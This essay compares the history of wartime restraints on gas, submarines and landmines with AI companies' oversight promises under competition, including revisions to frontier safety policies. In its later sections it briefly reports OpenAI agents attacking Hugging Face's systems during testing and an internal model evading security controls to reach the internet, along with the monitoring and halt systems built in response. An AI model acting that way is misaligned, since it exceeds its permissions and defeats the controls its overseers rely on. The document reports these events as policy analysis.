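Whether states want a restraint on a weapon depends on how useful the weapon is and how horrible it seems. It can seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, harms civilians or could set off a war. Usefulness usually counts for more. Nuclear weapons are far worse than poison gas, but while most states have given up gas, the states that have nuclear weapons keep them because nothing else can replace them.

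Whether states can carry it out depends on four conditions:

- The line is clear enough for both sides to know when someone has crossed it.
- Armed forces can obey the rule in practice.
- Each side can see whether the other is obeying.
- Only a few states have to agree.

Scharre and Lamberth found that total bans were more successful than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. The Cold War missile treaties worked for a time despite their complicated rules, but they needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. Whether an agreement was legally binding mattered little, since states broke binding treaties in both world wars and kept some unwritten understandings.

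A rule requiring human control of weapons meets these conditions poorly, because it permits the weapon and regulates how armies use it, and because small drones are so cheap that many states would have to comply. A rule requiring oversight of frontier AI would also regulate use, but for now only a handful of companies in a few countries would have to follow it. Lamberth and Scharre argued in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that "no AI" could never be as clear a line as "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI.

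The weakness of this account is that usefulness is much easier to judge afterwards. Gas looked like it could win a war in early 1915 but no longer did by 1939. It is too early to make that judgement about frontier AI, though company and government spending suggests they expect it to be very useful.

### How enemies behaved in 48 wars

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, tested reciprocity with statistics in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He argued that treaties work when both sides have publicly accepted them and can enforce them on each other. His data cover the wars between states from 1900 to 1991, 48 of them by Lamberth and Scharre's count. He split each war into pairs of enemies that fought each other. He and his assistants graded each side's compliance with the laws of war toward the other as full, high, low or none on nine subjects,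 including prisoners, civilians, gas, aerial bombing and conduct at sea.

In a draft of Morrow's later book, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), 41 per cent of the grades for which he had evidence were full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent noncompliance. Two enemies got the same grade on a subject 54 per cent of the time, and were more than one grade apart only 7 per cent of the time.

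Enemies' conduct could match for reasons other than reciprocity, since a long and bloody war may make both sides behave worse. Morrow therefore controlled for the war's intensity, the balance of power, the type of government and the subject of the rules, and used a statistical method meant to separate each side's effect on the other. Reciprocity remained one of the strongest influences on conduct, and it was between 28 and 162 per cent stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty than when one or neither had.

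Each side's conduct still only loosely matched its enemy's. When both sides had ratified and the enemy went from full compliance to none, a side's own conduct fell by only about one grade. Morrow writes that reciprocity in the laws of war "is not a tit-for-tat process". He also found that conduct was worst overall when just one side had ratified, worse even than when neither had, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to lead by example.

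Armies complied best with the rules on gas and worst with those on civilians. Between these extremes, compliance was generally lower when one soldier could more easily break the rule without orders. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner, but he can't use gas unless his commanders issue it. When soldiers commit crimes on their own, the enemy often can't tell whether they were following a policy and retaliates anyway. AI companies would have the same difficulty. If an evaluator found that nobody had reviewed one dangerous change, the cause might be a tired engineer or a company that has stopped reviewing changes.

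Most first violations came early. The daily chance that a side would commit its first violation fell by more than half within a month of fighting, and to about an eighth of its starting level within a year. Restraints may grow firmer with use, but it is equally possible that the governments most inclined to cheat had already done so, leaving the better-behaved ones in the later figures.

Morrow's grades cover a whole war at a time, so they can't show which side was responding to the other. When both sides complied, he could not tell whether they feared retaliation or had no wish to break the rule. Chilton's review of the finished book, *Gaming the Laws of War*, adds that the book leaves out civil wars, which are now more common than wars between states. Chilton illustrates the argument with German prison camps in the Second World War, where about 4 per cent of Western prisoners died and 57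 per cent of Soviet ones. The Western powers had ratified the treaty on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not. Ideology probably explains more of that difference than ratification does, because Germany was waging a war of extermination in the east.

### Submarines, 1914 to 1941

When the First World War began, a warship was allowed to stop an enemy merchant ship, search it and sometimes sink it, but only after giving a warning and getting the crew to safety. Submarines could hardly do this, because they had no room for another ship's crew and were easy to sink on the surface.

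German submarines mostly kept the rule at first. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, in effect blockading Germany. Germany retaliated in February 1915 by declaring a war zone around the British Isles, where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States asked both sides to hold back, and Scharre and Lamberth report that Germany agreed and Britain refused.

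Britain had also been arming its merchant ships since 1913, and during the war it told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. A German captain who obeyed the rule and surfaced to give warning might therefore come under fire from the ship he was warning.

On 7 May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed more than 1,000 people, 128 of them Americans. After further American protests, Germany ordered its captains in August not to sink passenger ships without warning. Attacks on merchant ships fell for the rest of the year, then rose and fell during 1916. In January 1917 Germany gave up restraint altogether, hoping to break the stalemate, and the United States declared war in April. The threat of American entry had restrained Germany, on and off, for about a year and a half, until its leaders decided they could win before American troops arrived in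 strength.

Governments reaffirmed the old rule in treaties of 1930 and 1936 without making it any easier for a submarine to follow. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to obey it. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on merchant ships that sailed unlit near Britain or used their radios when stopped, since a radio call could bring a warship. The United States did not try to keep the rule, and its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

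### Gas, 1915 to 1945

In 1899 European states agreed to ban projectiles that spread poison gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and Germany argued that this was legal because it had fired no projectiles. Britain replied with its own chlorine a few months later, but Germany kept using gas. Both sides moved on to gas shells, and by the end of the war gas had killed about 90,000 people.

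A 1925 treaty banned the use of gas in war, but many states declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used it first. Every major power had chemical weapons when the Second World War began. None made significant use of them on European battlefields, though Germany murdered vast numbers of people in gas chambers. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded.

Scharre and Lamberth give several reasons for the change. By 1939 generals knew that gas did little against troops with masks and that the enemy would retaliate with gas, so using it would make the war more horrible for both sides without deciding it. Commanders could also keep the stocks under central control. The rule was also simple. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, which "no gas" avoids. German and Polish troops apparently used gas in a few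 isolated incidents in Poland, but these did not lead to wider use.

In the same war, however, the restraint on bombing cities broke down. Britain and Germany both hoped at first to spare each other's civilians, but both allowed attacks on military targets, which were often in or near cities. On 24 August 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and each government believed it was only retaliating.

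### Mines and cluster munitions

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions didn't depend on reciprocity between great powers, because the United States, Russia and China never joined them. Talks in 1996 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any member can block a decision, produced only modest limits on anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and 122 countries signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997.

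Norway started a similar effort on cluster munitions in 2007. These weapons scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Wan and colleagues note that, unlike in the CCW, states in this Oslo process committed to a shared goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no one had a veto, and included campaign groups. The resulting 2008 convention has 111 signatories by their count. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since then.

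Since the Ottawa treaty, its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, so they did give something up. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) puts worldwide clearance in 2025 at 163 square kilometres of land and 115,000 mines. But many members had little need of mines, so restraint was easy for them. Finland, which has a long land border with Russia, joined only in 2012.

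Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made it riskier for neighbouring countries to observe the ban on anti-personnel mines. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the ban. They said that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably since their countries joined it, and that their forces needed freedom to choose new weapons. Finland announced its own plan to leave two weeks later, also citing the long-term danger from Russia.

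| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania left the cluster munition convention in March 2025, the first country to do so. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the mine ban while the war lasts. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada, the UN and legal experts all say that the treaty does not allow this. The treaty also prevents a country at war from completing a withdrawal until the fighting ends. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the mine ban, arguing that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines.

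The five observed the ban for roughly 13 to 22 years while Russia, which had never joined it, kept its mines. They left when they came to fear an invasion, not in response to a broken promise. A restraint that does not depend on a rival's behaviour can evidently last for years even if the rival never observes it, but it is still vulnerable to anything that makes the weapon look more necessary.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that new use and production are undermining the treaty, and reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. Withdrawals from the treaty can't explain that toll, because the earliest took effect four days before the end of the year.

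### Match it, punish it, or keep the rule

A party whose rival breaks a restraint can break it in return, punish the rival in some other way, or keep observing it for its own reasons. It can also combine these responses, but each protects a restraint under different conditions.

Matching a rival's breach works mainly as a threat. In the Second World War, the threat kept gas off European battlefields because each side believed the other would retaliate and expected to gain little by going first. The rule was also so clear that neither side was likely to break it by accident. Carrying out the threat has worked much less well. Britain's gas attack in 1915 and its raid on Berlin in 1940 were both retaliation, and both spread the practice they were meant to answer. Matching can still be lawful, and *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) argues that much of the law of war lets a party suspend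 a rule when its enemy breaks it.

**Punishing a breach in some other way** lets the injured party keep its own restraint. In the First World War, British and French troops reportedly tortured and killed Germans they caught carrying saw-edged bayonets, and Germany withdrew the weapon. The punishment was itself a crime, but it did not involve using saw-edged bayonets. American pressure also limited German submarine attacks on merchant ships for a time, without the United States sinking any merchant ships itself. This kind of response works only if the punishment hurts and the rival believes it will stop when he returns to the rule. Morrow found little sign that warring states regularly punished a breach on one subject by breaking the rules on another, although his test could have missed individual cases.

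A state can **keep the rule anyway**, as the Geneva Conventions require. They apply "in all circumstances" and forbid reprisals against prisoners and civilians. The Lieber Institute essay *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), by the political scientist Bryan Peeler, describes why a state might do this: to protect its reputation, gain the cooperation of civilians, and strengthen its claim to good treatment for its own soldiers later. Senator John McCain, a former prisoner of war, made that last argument after 2001 for applying the Conventions to terrorists who ignored them. Keeping the rule preserves it on one side but may not change the rival's conduct. Keeping the rule is also rare under pressure. Morrow found only seven cases, all concerning the wounded, in which a side chose to stay largely compliant while its enemy frequently committed major violations.

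### Replying to a rival that drops AI oversight

Matching a rival is a poor reply for an AI company because it does not remove the rival's lead. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that company A dropped its human checks and got three months ahead of company B in a year. If B drops its checks too, the two companies work at the same speed from then on, and A stays three months' work ahead. A gas attack in reply at least slowed the enemy's soldiers by forcing them into masks.

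Matching a rival that drops its human checks may also make everyone less safe. Suppose each company without human checks has a 2 per cent chance a year of causing an accident that harms the whole world. If only company A has dropped its checks, the yearly risk is 2 per cent. If company B follows, the risk rises to nearly 4 per cent, and B is exposed to it too.

If rivals A and B share a large enough danger, as armies do with the risk of accidental war, B is better off keeping its checks even when A drops its own. B would therefore not carry out a threat to drop them too, and A can work this out. Reciprocity is thus least reliable where the danger is greatest, unless A fears the same danger and keeps its own checks because of it.

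Matching a rival that drops a restraint makes some sense when the two companies are close. It stops the rival's lead from growing, and a company that expects to be matched within weeks has less to gain by going first. That expectation would deter a company that wanted a lasting advantage, but not one that only wanted to reach some goal a few months sooner.

Other penalties could deter A better than matching does. In the table, A gets 4 instead of 3 if it drops oversight while B keeps it, so a penalty worth more than 1 would deter A if it expected to be caught every time. If evaluators caught A half the time, the penalty would have to be worth more than 2. But a penalty that only hurts A still leaves B with 1, and B may be tempted to drop its checks as well, so the best penalty would also slow A down.

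**Export controls** can do both. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including chips that other countries make with American equipment. Lamberth and Scharre think such controls suit AI because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a few smuggled ones don't help much. They also describe how the effect wears off. From 2012 to 2021, the computing needed to reach a given level in image recognition halved about every nine months. At that rate, a rival could match a three-year-old result with a sixteenth of the original computing, but not the newest result. The controls also give companies a reason to design equipment without American parts.

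The bigger difficulty is that the United States imposed these export controls for reasons other than China dropping human oversight, and has not offered to lift them if China keeps it. A penalty that stays in place whatever a rival does gives the rival no reason to change. The controls could support an agreement on oversight only if the United States were willing to loosen them in return, giving up an advantage it wants for other reasons.

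Loss of market access would work better against companies than against governments, because an army has no customers to lose. A country with many paying customers could bar a company from selling AI systems there unless outside evaluators confirmed that the company's checks were in place. The company could still use its best model internally, including for automated AI research.

**Liability** would make a company pay for the damage its systems do. A company that dropped its checks alone would then bear more of the resulting harm, which moves the first payoff table towards the second. But liability applies only where a country's courts can enforce it, and a company can't pay more than it owns. A company with 50 billion dollars that caused 500 billion dollars of damage would pay for a tenth of it, so liability deters ordinary accidents much better than catastrophes.

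All of these need a government. AI companies have few ways to punish each other, and an agreement among them to shut out a careless competitor could break competition law.

### When the injured party is far behind

The best objection to relying on any of these responses is that a party far behind cannot punish anyone. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Germany bombed Polish cities in 1939, and Poland managed only one air raid on Germany in reply. Two of the cases that fit Morrow's model worst are Italy in the Second World War, which could not retaliate for attacks on its merchant ships, and North Korea, which could not bomb its enemies' cities. In each case the stronger side had little to fear from retaliation in kind.

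The same would happen if one AI company or country gained a large lead and then dropped its checks. A rival two years behind could drop its own checks without noticeably affecting the leader. The leader might also have a model good enough to widen the gap, an advantage no navy gained by sinking merchant ships.

The objection is weaker against penalties that a country can impose without a frontier model. The Netherlands has no leading AI company, but the most advanced chip factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A country that is behind in AI can still have customers, chips or courts that the leader needs. American protests restrained German submarines in 1915, when the United States was neutral and had only a small army. Morrow found that stronger states generally committed more violations, but that this tendency practically disappeared when both sides had ratified the treaty.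 He had no data, though, on a lead that grows by itself, which is what people in the AI industry fear.

The leading American companies are still only a few months apart, so each can still threaten another's position, and now is a better time to agree on penalties than after one has pulled away. A company with a long lead would lose the least by keeping human checks, because it could accept the delay and still be first. But it would then keep them only for its own reasons, and Morrow's seven cases are a weak basis for counting on that.

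## Have AI companies kept their oversight promises under competition?

AI companies began making written promises about oversight in 2023, when no law required it. In these documents, called frontier safety policies, a company lists the dangerous abilities its models might develop, describes how it will test for them, and promises safeguards before going further. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Each company also had to decide what it would do if a rival was less careful.

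### How the policies work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for most kinds of dangerous ability. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards are strong enough. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what those should be.

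A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and makes recommendations, which top management can accept or reject. OpenAI therefore decides where the threshold lies, whether a model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also makes these judgements itself, though its thresholds are different. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is AI research that runs five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. In February 2026, Anthropic's comparable threshold was a model that could fit two years of past progress into one. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which is close to Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's.

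### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on what it might do if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, it wrote when it announced the change, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that such a release had happened. It could then lower its safeguards only if that did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the other company.

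The reasoning is easiest to follow for misuse. Suppose 100 people want AI help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's safeguards would block 95 of them. If another company sells an equally capable model without safeguards, those 95 can use it instead, so OpenAI's refusals prevent little harm. The argument fails for loss of control, because a rival's runaway system does not make OpenAI's own system safer. A second careless company adds a second source of accidents, as in the example above, where the yearly risk rose from 2 per cent to nearly 4 per cent.

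Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others. The clause's conditions answer some of that criticism, but they only require OpenAI to stay somewhat more careful than the least careful company. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause so far.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a similar condition. In the 2025 versions, the company presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good if only one developer adopts them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Security against model theft is one example, since thieves could steal an equally capable model from a less careful company.

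### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's original promise was the strictest of the three. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger. By 2025, however, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and endangered the world anyway.

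On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It cited a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, it argued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

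Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told *TIME* more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." It added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It was acting on what rivals might do, much as Finland and its neighbours did when they left the landmine ban. It also gave a technical reason, saying that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid and that it preferred to require a strong argument that a model was safe.

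The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on where rivals stand:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model is handling the risk well | Match or exceed those rivals, and delay until it can |
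| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A rival is close and careless | No promise to delay |

The first promise applies when Anthropic would lose little by delaying. The second is reciprocal, but it requires strong evidence about every rival at once. If there were five rivals, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of providing such evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time. The last row describes the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to delay would matter most and Anthropic no longer makes one. Since April it has said it may pause in such cases anyway, and by July it had written in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

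Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded all AI companies' safety promises were worthless. Anthropic's defenders can say that it changed a rule openly before the rule required anything, and that a conditional promise the company means to keep is better than an absolute one it would drop under pressure. But outsiders valued the old promise because it was supposed to hold under that pressure.

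### What would the old promise have required?

Less than nine months later, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI research, the kind of threshold the old policy was meant for. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the finding on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about that.

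Under its policy as it stood in 2025, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards for a model that dramatically accelerated AI research, and would have had to stop if it lacked them. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have had them. Under the new policy, if a model crosses that threshold, the company commits to publishing risk reports, with outside review if it redacts them heavily, and to a list of security and monitoring projects, but none of these commitments requires it to stop.

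Anthropic had also redefined the threshold in July so that steady AI progress no longer counts as crossing it, even if progress would have slowed without AI's help. This made the threshold harder to reach, and critics could fairly suspect a company of moving a threshold it was about to cross. Anthropic then declared that it had crossed it anyway, which suggests that it wasn't using the new definition to hide a crossing. But the declaration had much milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under a policy that required a pause.

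### The movement the other way

In July 2026, while the companies' written promises were growing looser, *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help find a way for them to slow down together. Employees of the companies signed it but promised nothing on their companies' behalf. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI start-up Thinking Machines, commented under the statement that he signed because it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for this before the government got involved. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, thought coordination would work only if it was international, and warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

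Common knowledge would change nothing in the first payoff table, but in the second it could be decisive.

Two events prompted OpenAI's August pause. In July, its agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems during testing. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

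On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also built a new monitoring system, in which software checks each step a model takes and alerts staff if something looks like a serious security breach. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. This puts people on the loop, but only for the cases the software flags.

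OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the models being monitored. A pause is temporary, but the company will need this extra computing for as long as it keeps the monitoring system.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. Its framework required it to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Some training and testing of Astra continued because it met security requirements that OpenAI had just written. But OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the Critical level, earlier than the framework strictly required. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, as calling this a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned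 models. He also pointed to concern among OpenAI's own researchers.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because an internal model had got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. In November it published new rules in a post called *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before release, using a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

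Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, in the first of his two essays on pacing. He argued for slowing down because AI research had sped up since the summer and because of the Hugging Face incident, which he urged every company to treat as if it had happened to them. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he wrote, another year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic by mid-October, and OpenAI announced its own, narrower arrangements a month later.

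Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay on 30 November, saying that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who moved earlier. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

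The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improved. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this delayed some launches. Amodei called the third step, a 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research, an experiment and said the wait might get longer.

### Erosion, or a race to the top?

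Critics say competition is weakening the companies' promises. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the February revision and the fact that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark.

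Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, had made a related argument two months earlier in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepts that Amodei means what he says but thinks Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of that concern, since he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He compares company-approved evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. He thinks bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

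Amodei thinks companies push each other toward more responsible practices, which he calls a race to the top. He explains how this works most fully in his November essay. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few people do, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have the same effect. He accepts that commercial pressure also drives a race to the bottom, and that a leading company has more influence on others' practices but also speeds up the whole field.

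Mowshowitz (2026) picks out that last admission in his reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic runs two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. If the best practices are still far from good enough, as he believes, that is a bad trade, especially since Amodei thinks a company can also lead by example from second place. Mowshowitz does like the recruiting mechanism, but he worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want the job, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

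### What the evidence can settle so far

If companies pull each other upward, rivals should copy a costly step without a government telling them to. If competition erodes promises, companies should weaken them when a promise is about to become expensive, and the steps that survive should be cheap. The steps of 2026 compare like this:

| Step | What prompted it | Has a rival followed? | Cost to the first mover |
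|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause and monitoring | Its own agents' attack and Astra's test results | Anthropic delayed a training run in November, citing its own reasons | Two weeks of training, a large run on hold, and about 20 per cent extra computing where it monitors |
| OpenAI's September pause | An internal model reached the internet | No rival has announced a matching pause | Eleven days of its most advanced work |
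| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Faster AI research and OpenAI's July incident | OpenAI, with narrower access | Unwelcome findings in public |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | No incident | Too early to tell | Probably a few days for the delay and about two weeks for the wait, if it lasts |

The evaluators are Amodei's strongest evidence, because OpenAI did something similar within weeks. But both companies had pledged outside checks in the White House Accord, and both were reacting to the same incidents that summer. OpenAI had other reasons to act, so its decision doesn't show that it was following Anthropic's example.

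There is older evidence that companies copy each other's policies. OpenAI's 2025 framework credits Anthropic's policy as the parallel for its paired reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, and Meta's as a source for its criteria on which risks to track. Anthropic had said it wanted its approach to be "exportable", and this part did spread to OpenAI. Companies can copy loopholes too. By February 2026 all three leading companies had published conditions that depended on what rivals did.

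It is harder to judge how much the companies sacrificed by taking these steps. Anthropic's training delay is a weak test because it will probably put back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The company also announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, so the announcement couldn't reduce the amount raised in the share sale, which *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) puts at a record $81 billion. The delay does count somewhat against Karpf's prediction, since Anthropic accepted it in November although no rule required it and the company had given up a promise to pause in February.

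OpenAI probably gave up more, but its pauses fit neither explanation well. The company was responding to its own models, which had attacked an outside company and got past its security. A developer that can't trust its models inside its own network has reason to stop, regardless of what its rivals do. That kind of restraint can hold up under competition, but it may last only as long as the developer is alarmed. OpenAI resumed its most advanced work after eleven days, with better controls.

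The clearest support for the claim that competition erodes oversight promises comes from how OpenAI and Anthropic treated their thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity became relevant in August, and the company made a real sacrifice by slowing down. Anthropic's threshold for AI research became relevant in November, after the company had removed the pause that the threshold would once have triggered. These two cases point in opposite directions and are too few to show a pattern.

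Better evidence may come soon. It will include whether Anthropic extends its delay in January if its safety work is unfinished and a rival has released a stronger model in December, whether OpenAI keeps paying for monitoring through a year without incidents, and whether any other company adopts a waiting period before the law requires one. The first signs are mixed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A day earlier, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

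### Promises that their makers can change

OpenAI's clause, Google DeepMind's condition and Anthropic's table are all conditional commitments, meaning promises that lapse or loosen if rivals do not match them. The companies can also rewrite their policies for any other reason. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to give advance notice. It revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, mostly in small ways.

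National weapons policies work similarly. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons or waive the reviews it requires. OpenAI's clause is also a kind of waiver, although OpenAI has promised to announce any use of it. China supports a weapons treaty "when conditions are ripe", and Anthropic supports strict safety standards once the whole industry adopts them. China and Anthropic each decide whether their own condition has been met.

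The companies' policies are easier for outsiders to follow. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version of its policy, so critics could see exactly what it dropped in February. The Pentagon publishes its directive, but no public record shows how closely a crew supervised a particular strike.

The most capable military powers and AI companies also want different things from outside rules. The United States and Russia have resisted binding limits on autonomous weapons, whereas Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should ultimately judge whether every leading developer's systems are safe, and Amodei wants Congress to require much of what his company now does voluntarily. In September OpenAI promised to work with other companies on shared standards "with or without government support", and to press for international agreement on when AI development should slow or stop.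 Karpf suspects that such companies want only the rules that suit them. That suspicion is reasonable, but a rule that binds everyone would at least remove the reason Anthropic gave in February for no longer binding itself.

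## What happened when an AI company refused to allow autonomous weapons?

Anthropic could change its policy on developing AI at any time, but changing its agreement with the US military required the military's consent. That agreement had always barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from federal and military business. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government's attempt was legal.

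### A limit that existed only on paper

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it kept the two bans.

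Nothing in the software enforced Anthropic's restrictions. The company couldn't see what the military typed into Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems. With no way to verify compliance, it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

For two years this caused little conflict. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new department-wide AI platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

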